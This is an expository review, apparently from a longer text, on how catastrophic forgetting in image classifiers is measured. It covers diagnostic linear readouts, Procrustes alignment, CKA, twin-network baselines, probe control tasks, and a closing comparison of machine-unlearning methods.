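A diagnostic readout does not show how the representation moved. The representation may have rotated rigidly, or it may have stretched and sheared in ways that a new linear readout can undo. Procrustes alignment tests for the first possibility. It shifts, rotates and uniformly scales the later representations to bring them as close as possible to the earlier representations of the same images, then applies the old readout to the aligned representations. It uses no labels, only the pairing of each image's earlier and later representations.

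Let the matrices X and Y hold the earlier and later representations, with one row per image and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean so that both clouds are centred on zero. The alignment finds the scale s and the matrix R that minimise

‖X − sYR‖,

where R can be any rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition, a standard way to factorise a matrix, gives YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, and the best R is UVᵀ. After adding back the mean of the earlier representations, one can run the old readout on the aligned points. With s fixed at 1, the minimum is the Procrustes distance that Harvey and colleagues analyse.

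Suppose that the old readout's accuracy on task B is 30%, the new readout's is 70%, and alignment raises the old readout's to 50%. Then rigid movement and uniform scaling account for 20 of the 40 points between the two readouts, and the other 20 need a more flexible correction. Alignment closed about half the gap in the network that Anthes and colleagues studied. The alignment should be fitted on training images and tested on others because it can overfit. For a representation of 512 numbers, R has 130,816 free parameters.

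If the old readout works again after alignment, the geometry it relies on has survived. If it still fails, the information may still be there. In the earlier example, the A images are at (2, ±1), the B images are at (−2, ±1), and the old readout uses the sign of x₁. If later training shears the points, sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂), one A image lands at (−1, −1) and one B image at (1, 1), so the old readout gets both wrong. Aligning the points with the best rotation still leaves these two on the wrong sides. But a new linear readout that uses the sign of x₁ − 3x₂ classifies all four images correctly.

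### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a single score for how similar two representations are, without using labels or any readout. Kornblith and colleagues introduced it as a way to compare layers and networks. With X and Y centred as before, the usual linear version is

CKA(X,Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA compares two tables, one computed from X and the other from Y. Each table has a row and a column for every image, and each entry is the dot product of two images' representations. If each table is treated as one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 if the tables are the same apart from an overall scale, and 0 if the vectors are orthogonal.

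Several papers on forgetting print the formula with an error. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* and *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) both square the two norms in the denominator. This has to be a misprint, because a representation compared with itself would then not score 1. The four original points, for example, would score 1/272.

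CKA ignores shifts, rotations, uniform scaling and reordering of the units, but Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made it sensitive to stretching and shearing. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear change cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many units as there are images, except in degenerate cases. Some layers of image networks have more units than the training set has images, so such a measure would be useless for them.

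The drawback of this choice is that CKA is sensitive to changes that a linear readout could easily undo. The table shows the results of all the tests on the four-image example.

| Change to (x₁, x₂) | Old readout | Old readout after Procrustes alignment | Best new linear readout | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation to (−x₂, x₁) | 2 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 1.00 |
| Shear to (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂) | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 0.46 |
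| Stretch to (x₁, 10x₂) | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 0.28 |
| Projection to (0, x₂) | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 0.24 |
| Projection to (x₁, 0) | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 0.97 |

After the stretch, even the old readout still gets every image right. Yet the stretch's CKA is almost as low as that of the projection to (0, x₂), which destroys all the information the task needs. A low CKA therefore doesn't imply that the network has lost information.

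A high score doesn't imply that the information survived, either. The projection to (x₁, 0) scores 0.97 and keeps the information needed to tell A from B. But if the old task had been to tell the upper two points from the lower two, the same projection would have removed all the relevant information, and CKA would still be 0.97. The score depends mostly on the directions in which the points vary most, whether or not the task uses them. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that removing low-variance directions from the representations of real networks hardly changed CKA, even when the accuracy of new readouts fell significantly.

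Harvey and colleagues help explain this behaviour. Suppose we assign random target values to the images, fit a strongly penalised linear readout to each of the two representations, and measure how well the readouts' outputs agree. The agreement, averaged over all such random tasks and normalised, equals linear CKA. The old task is only one of the many tasks in that average, so it can survive while most of the others change, or fail while most of them stay the same. Harvey and colleagues also prove that Procrustes distance is stricter, because a small distance (after suitable normalisation) guarantees that the readouts agree closely on average, but close average agreement does not guarantee a small distance when the two representations differ in many directions at once.

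A few unusual images can also distort CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) calculated how CKA changes when some points move far in one direction while the rest stay put. Suppose only one image among 10,000 moves, it was typical before it moved, and the points effectively spread over 100 dimensions. CKA then falls towards about 0.001 as the image moves further away. A new readout would lose at most a tiny amount of accuracy, because the other 9,999 representations haven't changed. The paper also proves that moving a whole class away from the others can lower CKA sharply while keeping the classes just as separable.

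These weaknesses affect how to read an influential early result. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image networks on two tasks and compared each layer before and after training on the second. CKA stayed high in the lower layers and fell steeply in the higher ones, and they concluded that the higher layers were the main source of forgetting. The 2022 probing paper repeated one of their set-ups with diagnostic readouts and compared the results with their CKA scores. In a ResNet, a common type of image network, CKA was 0.78 at the fourth block and 0.31 at the fifth, but diagnostic accuracy on the first task fell by 1.1 points at both. At the sixth block, CKA was 0.22 and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. The fourth block of a VGG network, another common type, had a much higher CKA of 0.66 but lost slightly more accuracy, 6.1 points. At the ResNet's second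 block, where CKA was 0.93, diagnostic accuracy rose by 1.3 points. CKA measures only the size of a change, so it cannot show whether the change is an improvement.

Besides using CKA, Ramasesh and colleagues reset the highest layers below the readout after training on the second task, giving them back the weights they had after the first. Accuracy on the first task increased significantly, which is good evidence that changes in those layers cause the errors. But this test cannot separate the two causes, because the reset restores the representation that the old readout learned to use. Accuracy would recover whether the changed layers had lost the information or only moved it.

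## How much of the lost accuracy in image classifiers is readout misalignment?

Readout misalignment accounts for most of the accuracy that image classifiers lose on old tasks, at least when each task has its own head. In the networks from *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, it accounts for between about two thirds and four fifths of the loss in accuracy.

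Xiong, Ren and Urtasun (2019), in *Learning to Remember from a Multi-Task Teacher*, ran an early version of the test. They trained a network on one task and then another, fitting new readouts for the first task at intervals during the second. The new readouts lost much less accuracy than the original head, but still lost more than 15% within 300 training steps. Xiong and colleagues preferred this test to measuring savings because the number of steps a network needs to relearn a task depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate.

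### The ten-task experiment

Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on ten tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. They made 50 passes through each task's images and gave each task its own head. They used plain fine-tuning, with no measures against forgetting.

Right after training on the first task, the network classified 82.2% of that task's test images correctly. After the tenth task, its accuracy on those images was 20.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. A new linear readout on the final backbone scored 64.8%, recovering 44.0 of the 61.4 lost points, or 72%. The other 17.4 points, or 28%, are information loss.

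This calculation assumes that a new readout would also have scored 82.2% right after the first task. If it had scored two points more, information loss would be 19.4 points, or 32% of the drop. The table shows the same calculation for four other cases from the paper.

| Network and tasks | Old task, before | Old task, at the end | New readout, at the end | Misalignment | Information loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
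| ResNet-18, ten CIFAR-100 tasks | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% | 72% | 28% |
| The same, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% | 79% | 21% |
| ResNet-101, ten CIFAR-100 tasks | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% | 76% | 24% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then birds | 71.6% | 50.9% | 64.5% | 66% | 34% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet then indoor scenes | 71.6% | 53.6% | 66.4% | 71% | 29% |

In the last two rows, the network first learned the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and was then trained on either 200 species of birds or 67 kinds of indoor scene. It lost about a third as many points of accuracy as the CIFAR-100 networks, but the split between the two causes was similar.

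The calculation fails if the network barely learned the old task. Davari and colleagues also ran the CIFAR-100 sequence in an "online" version, in which the network trains on each image only once. Its accuracy on the first task was 18.6% right after training on that task and 12.2% at the end of the sequence, but a new readout trained at the end scored 39.8%. Subtracting 39.8 from 18.6 would give an information loss of minus 21 points. The new readout probably scored higher because it could train on the old images for longer and use features from the nine later tasks. In such cases, measuring the information loss also requires the score of a new readout trained right after the first task.

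### Width, depth and the loss function

Bigger networks forget as much as smaller ones when forgetting is measured by output accuracy. The three CIFAR-100 networks in the table ended within 1.4 points of each other on the first task. Ramasesh and colleagues found the same in 2020 with three kinds of image network. Widening them to roughly ten times as many weights made them better at each task but hardly changed the percentage drop in accuracy.

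Measured with the diagnostic readouts, however, information loss on the first task fell from 17.4 points to 12.8 in the wider network and to 15.0 in the deeper one. The improvement from depth could be noise, since the task has only 1,000 test images. But averaged over all ten tasks, new readouts scored 70.8% on the original network, 74.2% on the wider one and 72.4% on the deeper one, and those differences are harder to attribute to the choice of test images. Misalignment grew as information loss shrank, rising from 44.0 points to 49.3 in the wider network, so output accuracy didn't improve.

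The loss function affects the accuracy of new readouts about as much as width does. The networks above were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which rewards a high probability for the correct answer. When Davari and colleagues used a supervised contrastive loss instead, new readouts for the first task scored 70.4% on the original network at the end of the sequence, 74.3% on the wide one and 71.9% on the deep one, about 4 to 6 points higher than with cross-entropy. A network trained with the contrastive loss has no readout of its own, so it has no output accuracy or misalignment to measure. It needs a classifier added after training, such as the nearest-average readout described earlier.

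With cross-entropy, diagnostic accuracy on the first task kept falling for several tasks, whereas with the contrastive loss it dropped once, when the second task began, and then stayed level or rose slightly. SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels, started lower but also levelled off after one drop. These patterns persisted in a sequence of 200 tasks, each with five ImageNet classes.

### A smaller network, with Procrustes alignment

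Anthes and colleagues used a network with only four convolutional layers. They trained it first on CIFAR-10, then on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with a new head for each task. They repeated the sequence five times, assigning classes to tasks at random, so that a few unusually similar tasks could not determine the result.

Misalignment was again the largest part of the drop in accuracy. Procrustes alignment closed only about half the gap between the old heads and the new readouts, so the representations of an old task had partly moved as a rigid whole and partly changed shape, in ways that a new linear readout could still correct.

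Anthes and colleagues then widened the last hidden layer. The wider networks learned each task no better at first, but they lost less information afterwards, their representations changed shape less, and their readouts were less misaligned. Davari and colleagues also found less information loss in wider networks, but misalignment grew in their wide ResNet. Several differences between the experiments might explain this disagreement. Anthes and colleagues widened one layer of a pretrained network and averaged the damage over all later stages of training, while Davari and colleagues widened every layer of an untrained network and measured the damage at the end.

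### Which layers lose the information?

Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two five-class tasks, each with its own head. Davari and colleagues compared diagnostic readouts for the first task with CKA scores, as described earlier, and the table gives the full ResNet results of that comparison. "Before" and "after" refer to training on the second task.

| Block | New readout, before | New readout, after | Change in points | CKA |
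|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| 6 (just below the readout) | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 63.6%. A new readout on the last block recovers about three quarters of the lost accuracy, much as in the ten-task sequence.

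Despite the low CKA at the fifth block, only the last block lost much information that a linear readout could use. Before training on the second task, a linear readout from the last block was 5.8 points more accurate on the first task than one from the block below it. Afterwards, the difference was only 1.1 points, so training on the second task removed most of what the last block had added. In a VGG network, the losses began at a lower layer, with 2.9 points lost at the third block.

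Ramasesh and colleagues had other evidence that the lower layers survive training on a second task. They froze the lowest layers after the first task and trained only the rest on the second, which hardly reduced accuracy on that task. The features in the frozen layers evidently suited both tasks, so they needed little change.

They also trained a linear classifier for the first task on the activations of all layers at once, after the network had learned the second task.

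| | ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy, before the second task | 77.1% | 79.7% | 86.9% |
| Network's own accuracy, after it | 59.2% | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| Linear classifier on all layers, after it | 75.9% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 42.0% | 54.3% | 44.7% |

The classifier recovered 93% of the drop in the ResNet, 96% in the VGG and 83% in the DenseNet, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones. The last row rules out that any large enough set of activations would recover the accuracy. But a classifier that reads every layer can bypass the damaged ones, and this one relied more on earlier layers than a classifier trained before the second task did. The result therefore shows that the information survived somewhere in the network, but not that replacing the last layer would be enough to use it.

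The version of the paper published in 2021 nevertheless describes the change in the higher layers as "subspace erasure". Ramasesh and colleagues took the few directions in which a layer's representations vary most (three for the ResNet) and measured how much two such sets of directions overlap:

overlap = ‖VᵀU‖² / k,

where the columns of V and U are the two sets and k is the number of directions in each. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal. After the second task, the main directions for first-task images in the higher layers overlapped little with what they had been. They overlapped strongly with the main directions for second-task images.

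The network had thus begun to represent old images in the space it used for new ones. Such a change can happen without any loss of information. In the earlier four-image example, the points (±2, ±1) vary most along the horizontal axis. After a 90-degree rotation they vary most along the vertical axis, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0, but a new readout still classifies all four images correctly.

### Retraining the upper layers

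Murata, Toyota and Ohara (2020), in *What is Happening Inside a Continual Learning Model?*, located the damage by retraining layers instead of using linear readouts. They trained a network on a sequence of tasks, froze its layers up to a chosen depth, gave the layers above new random weights, and retrained those layers on data from all the tasks together. They then compared the result with a network trained on all the tasks together from the start. If the frozen layers had lost nothing useful, the two networks should do equally well.

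The networks had one shared head and learned five tasks of two classes each. On MNIST's handwritten digits, retraining only the output layer was enough to match the comparison network. A small ResNet fell short of its comparison network from the fourth of six depths on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from the second on CIFAR-10. Murata and colleagues inferred that harder tasks cause forgetting in shallower layers, but three datasets are little evidence for such a rule, and the MNIST network was different and simpler.

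They found damage at shallower depths than the block-by-block readouts showed, perhaps partly because of the choice of comparison. A network trained on all ten classes together can learn features that distinguish classes from different tasks, but training on two classes at a time doesn't encourage a network to learn them. The shortfall therefore includes features the sequential network never had as well as features it lost.

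Ramasesh and colleagues ran a related test that avoids this problem by retraining the upper layers on the first task alone. They first reset those layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Retraining the top few stages restored nearly all the original accuracy. Some networks exceeded their original accuracy, which suggests that the second task had improved their middle layers.

### When only the readout changes

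The MNIST result is close to a pure case of readout failure, and Ramasesh and colleagues analysed such a case mathematically. Suppose a network has a shared head and a single output,

f(x) = Σ θᵢ gᵢ(x),

where the gᵢ are the numbers in the representation and the θᵢ are the readout weights. While the network learns the second task, the backbone stays frozen and only the weights θᵢ change. A training step then changes the output for an old image x by

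Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′),

where the sum runs over the new images x′, and Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' representations.

If the old and new representations are orthogonal, every Θ is zero and the network forgets nothing, however much the readout weights change. If the second task is identical to the first, the step just trains the network further on the first. So the model predicts little forgetting when tasks are very similar or very different, and the most at intermediate similarity.

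Ramasesh and colleagues tested the prediction about similarity by blending images and labels from the old task into the new one. Accuracy on the old task fell furthest when the old task made up 10–20% of the blend, rather than when it was absent. This result supports the prediction, but it doesn't show that the forgetting arose in the readout, because the backbone could also change.

### Fifty tasks

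To study how information loss develops over longer task sequences, Kim and colleagues trained a nine-block ResNet on 50 tasks, each with two CIFAR-100 classes or five ImageNet classes, and fitted new readouts for the first task. At the last block, information loss rose for about ten tasks and then fluctuated around a plateau. It reached the plateau sooner in deeper blocks and later in wider networks.

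At the plateau, the network still retained some of what it had learned. Kim and colleagues compared networks using their representation discrepancy, the error left after the best linear map between two sets of representations. At every block, the final network was much closer to the network after the first task than an untrained network was. The discrepancy also tracked the fall in diagnostic accuracy fairly well, with a linear fit explaining 88% of the variation on CIFAR-100 and 74% on ImageNet.

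They also derived an upper limit on the discrepancy D at a given layer:

D ≤ C · S · (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1).

Here S is the "size" of the layer's representation space, which is the length of its longest representation of any old-task training input. ω is the distance that the representations in the layer below have moved, divided by that layer's size, and C depends on the network and the data. As ω grows, the fraction rises from 0 to a peak of about 1.21 and then falls towards 1. (The paper gives the peak as about 1.35, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) If the representations keep moving further with each task, the limit rises at first and then levels off at C · S, which is higher for layers with larger representations.

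The measurements matter more than the upper limit, which doesn't determine what the network does. Across the nine blocks, the fall in diagnostic accuracy increased roughly in proportion to S. But S also increased steadily with depth, so nine blocks of one network cannot show whether S or depth is responsible. Deeper blocks may lose more accuracy because they have more to begin with, as in the two-task ResNet, where new readouts on deeper blocks started from higher accuracy.

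### What the researchers concluded

Xiong and colleagues still considered the loss of information significant, and proposed protecting the representation while relearning the output layer from a few examples. Davari and colleagues emphasised how much information survived, concluding that plain fine-tuning harms representations far less than output accuracy suggests. They added that researchers who look only at output accuracy will misjudge the benefits of larger networks. They limited these conclusions to tasks with separate heads, and cautioned that results might differ for a sequence of less similar tasks, such as photographs followed by sketches.

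Anthes and colleagues went further, arguing that hidden layers largely keep the information even when nothing restricts their training. They suggested that correcting the readout alone might prevent catastrophic forgetting, leaving the backbone free to learn. They also found that features learned on other tasks accounted for only part of the new readouts' accuracy, which jumped once the network had trained on the task itself.

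## Does a good diagnostic readout prove that the old task was remembered?

A good score from a diagnostic readout doesn't prove that a network remembers the old task. It shows that the representation separates the old classes now, but the network may have learned the useful features from other tasks, or may have had them before any training. Features that distinguish cows from horses, such as ear and muzzle shape, also help distinguish cats from dogs. A new readout could use these features even if the network had lost everything it learned from pictures of cats and dogs.

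In the earlier example, a new readout scored 82% immediately after the network was trained on task B and 70% after several later tasks. If a readout fitted just before training on B had already scored 66%, that training would have added only 16 points, and 12 of those would since have been lost.

### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues divide the accuracy a network has lost on a task by the accuracy it gained while training on it. For diagnostic readouts, the relative forgetting of task j after task i is

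[A*(j,j) − A*(i,j)] / [A*(j,j) − A*(j−1,j)],

which for task B is 12/16 = 0.75. The same formula works for output accuracy. The network's own head for B had no training before B, so it started at the guessing level of 10%, rose to 80% and fell to 30%. Its relative forgetting is 50/70 = 0.71. The representation lost far fewer points than the output did, but it lost a slightly larger share of what it had gained.

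These figures are consistent with the finding that misalignment accounts for most of the drop in output accuracy. Training on task B raised output accuracy by 70 points, but a new readout could have gained 56 of those points before the network was trained on any images from B. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a head to features that already existed, and misalignment later undid that fit. The backbone learned much less from B, and then lost most of what it had learned.

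The absolute loss is more useful for someone who wants to repair the network by refitting its last layer, because the repair would achieve 70%. Relative forgetting is the better measure of whether learning task B left a lasting trace, but it is more sensitive to small changes in the scores because it divides by a small number. If the readout before task B had scored 64% instead of 66%, relative forgetting would be 12/18 = 0.67, which is lower than at the output instead of higher.

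Hess and colleagues split MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into 20 tasks of five classes. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 19 of them and held out the last. On the sixth task, the output and the representation both lost nearly all the accuracy they had gained. Later tasks followed the same pattern, but the first few did not. For the first task, the accuracy loss measured by new readouts levelled off after one or two more tasks, while output accuracy kept falling. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* reports most of its detailed results for the first task, where representations look most robust. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) accepts the before-and-after comparison as evidence that representations do forget.

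### Training a twin without the task

The first task may look well remembered because later tasks train the same features. A network learns to detect edges and textures from whichever photographs come first, and training on later photographs maintains those features. To test this explanation, Hess and colleagues trained a second network on the same sequence with one task left out. They then fitted new readouts for the missing task to both networks and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the original's. Because the second network was never trained on that task, only a positive difference is evidence of memory specific to it.

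They did this for each of the first nine tasks. Right after training on a task, the original network led its twin by 12 to 23 points, with an average of 15. By the end of the sequence, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.3 points, with an average of 1.0. The first task had the largest initial lead, 23.4 points, which fell to 0.1 by the end. However, the twin for that task was an untrained network when the initial lead was measured, so the initial lead also included features that a network would learn from any photographs.

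All nine final differences are positive, which is weak evidence that a little specific memory survives. Hess and colleagues considered the errors too large to draw that conclusion, and the nine comparisons aren't independent because they share the same original networks.

A high diagnostic score at the end of the sequence was no evidence that the network remembered a particular task, since a twin trained without that task scored about as well. The test doesn't show that the features learned from each task were erased, because the original network might have kept them while the twin learned equally useful ones from its other training.

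Hess and colleagues repeated the test with a supervised contrastive loss and with Barlow Twins, a training method that uses no labels. The final differences again averaged almost zero. Davari and colleagues had earlier found that when a network trains with a contrastive loss, diagnostic accuracy on the first task drops once and then stays level. Given these results, the accuracy could stay level because the network learns the same features from later tasks.

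### The reply from Anthes and colleagues

Anthes and colleagues raised the transfer objection against their own results. Features from earlier tasks couldn't fully explain those results, because diagnostic accuracy jumped when the network trained on the task itself. Accuracy then stayed above its level from just before that training while the network learned several more tasks, so they concluded that the network had preserved some of the new information.

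The invented numbers for task B fit both groups' views. Diagnostic accuracy ends at 70%, above the 66% from before training on the task, which is the pattern Anthes and colleagues observed. The network has still lost three quarters of the accuracy it gained from that training, as Hess and colleagues would stress. Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare the final accuracy with the accuracy before training on the task or right after it.

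Comparing the final accuracy with the accuracy just before training on task B can also overstate how much the network retained from B. Later tasks can improve the features available for B, so a network that never trained on B might have improved from 66% to 69% by the end of the sequence. Training on B would then account for one point of the original network's 70% rather than four. Anthes and colleagues didn't train such a network, so their result can't separate features preserved from task B from features learned on later tasks.

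The way they averaged their results may also have made memory look better. They lined up the accuracy curves of all ten tasks so that each began when the network learned that task. Only early tasks are followed by many others, so the right-hand end of the averaged curve comes from early tasks alone. In the experiments by Hess and colleagues, those were the tasks the network seemed to forget least.

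Some of the disagreement may be real. Anthes and colleagues used a much smaller network and pretrained it on CIFAR-10, so it had general image features before the first task in the sequence. Training on a new task might then disturb the backbone less. However, Hess and colleagues also tried pretrained weights and found that a strong initial representation doesn't always prevent forgetting. The dataset probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since Hess and colleagues reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-100. The most direct way to settle the matter would be to run the twin test on the network that Anthes and colleagues used, which no one has done.

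### A replication with memorised examples

Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the before-and-after comparison on CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 on a sequence of tasks and tracked the diagnostic accuracy of new readouts for the fifth task. It rose when the network learned that task, then quickly fell back to about its earlier level.

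They also tried the comparison on examples that should be hard to classify with borrowed features. A network "memorises" a training example, in the sense they use, if it labels the example correctly only when that example was in its training data. A mislabelled image is one case, and so is a picture of an unusual-looking animal. The memorisation score of image i is

P(correct label, trained with i) − P(correct label, trained without i),

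averaged over many training runs. To estimate it, they trained 250 networks on random halves of the dataset and compared those that had seen an image with those that hadn't. An image with a score near 1 offers what looks like an ideal test of memory, because general features shouldn't be enough to classify it.

Accuracy on the high-scoring images rose and fell just as it did on ordinary test images. Readouts fitted to the network at other points in the sequence classified a substantial share of even the highest-scoring images correctly. Kozal and colleagues concluded that scores computed from ordinary training on the whole dataset may not identify what a network memorises when it learns one task at a time.

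One possible reason is that scores fall when a network learns fewer classes, as their own results showed. An image that a network has to memorise when choosing among a hundred classes may be easy to classify when choosing among ten. The high-scoring images also came from the task's training set, which was used to fit the readouts, and a readout can partly memorise the images it is fitted to. The replication therefore supports the result on ordinary images, but leaves open whether a network keeps memories of individual examples.

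### Keeping a copy after every task

Someone who only wants a good general representation might not mind losing task-specific features. Zhang and colleagues took roughly this view in 2022. They judged representations by fine-tuning the network on tasks held out of the sequence, and found that results on these tasks kept improving as the network learned more tasks. They concluded that representations don't forget catastrophically, and that forgetting and representation quality are largely separate issues, though they listed the erasure of old features as one possible reason the improvement was slower than with joint training.

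Hess and colleagues tested how much faster the representation would improve if it forgot nothing. They saved a copy of the network after every task, passed each image through all the copies, joined the resulting representations end to end, and fitted one linear readout to the combined representation. This ensemble learned the same things as the ordinary network, in the same order, but kept what the network had learned after each task.

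On the task that neither had seen, accuracy rose by 27.4% with the ensemble and 9.3% with the ordinary network, excluding the gain from the first task. These appear to be percentages of the accuracy after the first task, not percentage points. Compared with an untrained network, the ensemble gained 36.5 points in total and the ordinary network 24.9. The figures are consistent if accuracy after the first task was about 64%, in which case the later tasks added about 18 points to the ensemble's accuracy and 6 to the ordinary network's.

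The ensemble had an unfair advantage because its readout received 19 representations, which gave it many more numbers to work with. Hess and colleagues therefore compressed the joined representation to the size of a single one, keeping the directions in which it varied most. The compressed version did slightly worse than the full ensemble but still clearly better than the ordinary network. The features the network lost were useful well beyond the tasks it learned them from, so representation learning and forgetting aren't separate issues in this experiment.

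### Data the network never saw together

An ensemble that forgets nothing still does worse than a network trained on all the data at once. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining difference to features that a network can learn only when it is trained on certain data together.

They first showed this with handwritten digits. One task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the other was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test combined elements of both tasks by using noisy images to tell odd digits from even ones. New readouts did better on the ensemble than on the network trained on one task after the other, and better still on a network trained on both tasks together. The ensemble contained features for odd and even digits and features that were robust to noise, but its training had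 never required features that did both.

The effect also appeared without any change of task. When CIFAR-100 and a 100-class part of ImageNet were each divided at random into four equal parts, the ensemble again performed worse than a network trained on all the parts so far. That network had gone through the same stages of repeated training, so a declining ability to learn shouldn't explain its advantage. The ensemble doesn't perfectly represent a single network that never forgets, because separate copies can't combine what they have learned, but a further experiment suggested that this made little difference.

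The same problem arises when the parts contain different classes, since a network that learns cats and dogs first, then cows and horses, never has to tell a cat from a cow. This may have inflated the damage that Murata and colleagues measured by comparing their network with a jointly trained one. Comparing the network with its own earlier checkpoints avoids the problem.

### Choosing the comparison

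How much a network seems to remember depends on the baseline subtracted from its diagnostic accuracy. The table subtracts each of four baselines from the 70% accuracy that a new readout reaches on task B at the end. The scores for the untrained network and the twin are also invented.

| Baseline | Its accuracy on task B | Points by which 70% exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among the ten classes | 10% | 60 |
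| An untrained network of the same design | 40% | 30 |
| The network just before task B | 66% | 4 |
| A twin trained on every task except B | 69% | 1 |

An untrained network is the simplest baseline after guessing, and linear readouts fitted to one can be surprisingly accurate. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted such readouts at several depths of an image network before training it. The network's random layers cut the error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

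The baseline has to use the same design as the trained network. Resnick, Zhan and Bruna (2019), in *Probing the State of the Art*, fitted linear readouts to several untrained networks. An untrained ResNet-50 scored 37.6% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 14.2% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. An untrained version of TimeCycle, a network for tracking objects in video, scored 81.3% and 61.8% on the same two datasets. After its usual training on video, TimeCycle scored 67.2% and 38.9%. With a design like TimeCycle's, a diagnostic accuracy of 60% would not be evidence that the network had learned anything in training.

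Even the right untrained baseline can rule out only features that exist before training as the explanation for a good readout. Ramasesh and colleagues, for example, showed that a classifier reading all layers did much better on a network trained on two tasks than on an untrained one. A network trained only on the second task would have been a stricter comparison, because it would also show how much of the result that task's features could explain.

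### Control tasks

Researchers who study language models worry more about a different problem, which is that a readout may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. If the real task is to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the control task assigns every distinct word one of the same 45 labels at random. "Dog" might always count as a verb and "run" as an adverb. The random labels reflect nothing about language, so a readout can do well only by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

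selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In a test on ELMo, a linear readout scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A small neural network readout scored 97.3% and 92.8%, giving a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was only 0.1 points better on the real task but much more able to memorise, which is another reason to prefer linear readouts.

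Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear readouts were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Accuracy may have been higher on the first layer partly because each word's identity was easier to read from it.

A weakness of this method is that it attributes accuracy on the control task entirely to the readout, when some representations make random labels easier to learn than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) illustrates the problem with a different kind of probe, which scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. The probe ranked worst in the comparison on selectivity, the gap between those two scores, which contradicted the paper's other tests. If the probe alone were responsible for its accuracy on the control task,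 it should have learned the random labels from any representation.

Control tasks don't carry over directly from words to photographs. A word seen in training appears again in testing, so a readout can reuse the label it memorised. If every photograph had its own random label, no readout could predict the labels of new photographs. A version for images would need labels tied to something that recurs, such as randomly chosen groups of classes.

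Control tasks don't rule out transfer. A network can encode the difference between cats and dogs using features it learned from cows and horses, and a readout using those features could be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks' internal workings, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, but only a comparison with another network would show where the features came from.

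### A class the network never saw

A study of data deletion shows how much the comparison matters. "Machine unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of chosen training data from a network without retraining it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used several of these methods to delete one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet-18. They also trained a network from scratch without that class, then froze each backbone and fitted a new linear readout for all ten classes.

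| Network | Own output, deleted class | New readout, deleted class | New readout, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| After SCRUB | 0.0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| After SSD | 0.0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| After POUR-P | 0.0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

The retrained network had never learned the deleted class, but a new readout still recognised 45.1% of that class's images, far more than the 10% expected from guessing. The 46.0% recognised after SCRUB is therefore almost exactly what one would expect if nothing that a linear readout could detect had survived deletion, although SCRUB still differed from retraining on other measures. Comparing SCRUB's score only with guessing would make it look like strong evidence that the class had survived. After POUR-P, the readout scored 38 points above the retrained network's score,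 which is much better evidence that information about the class remained.

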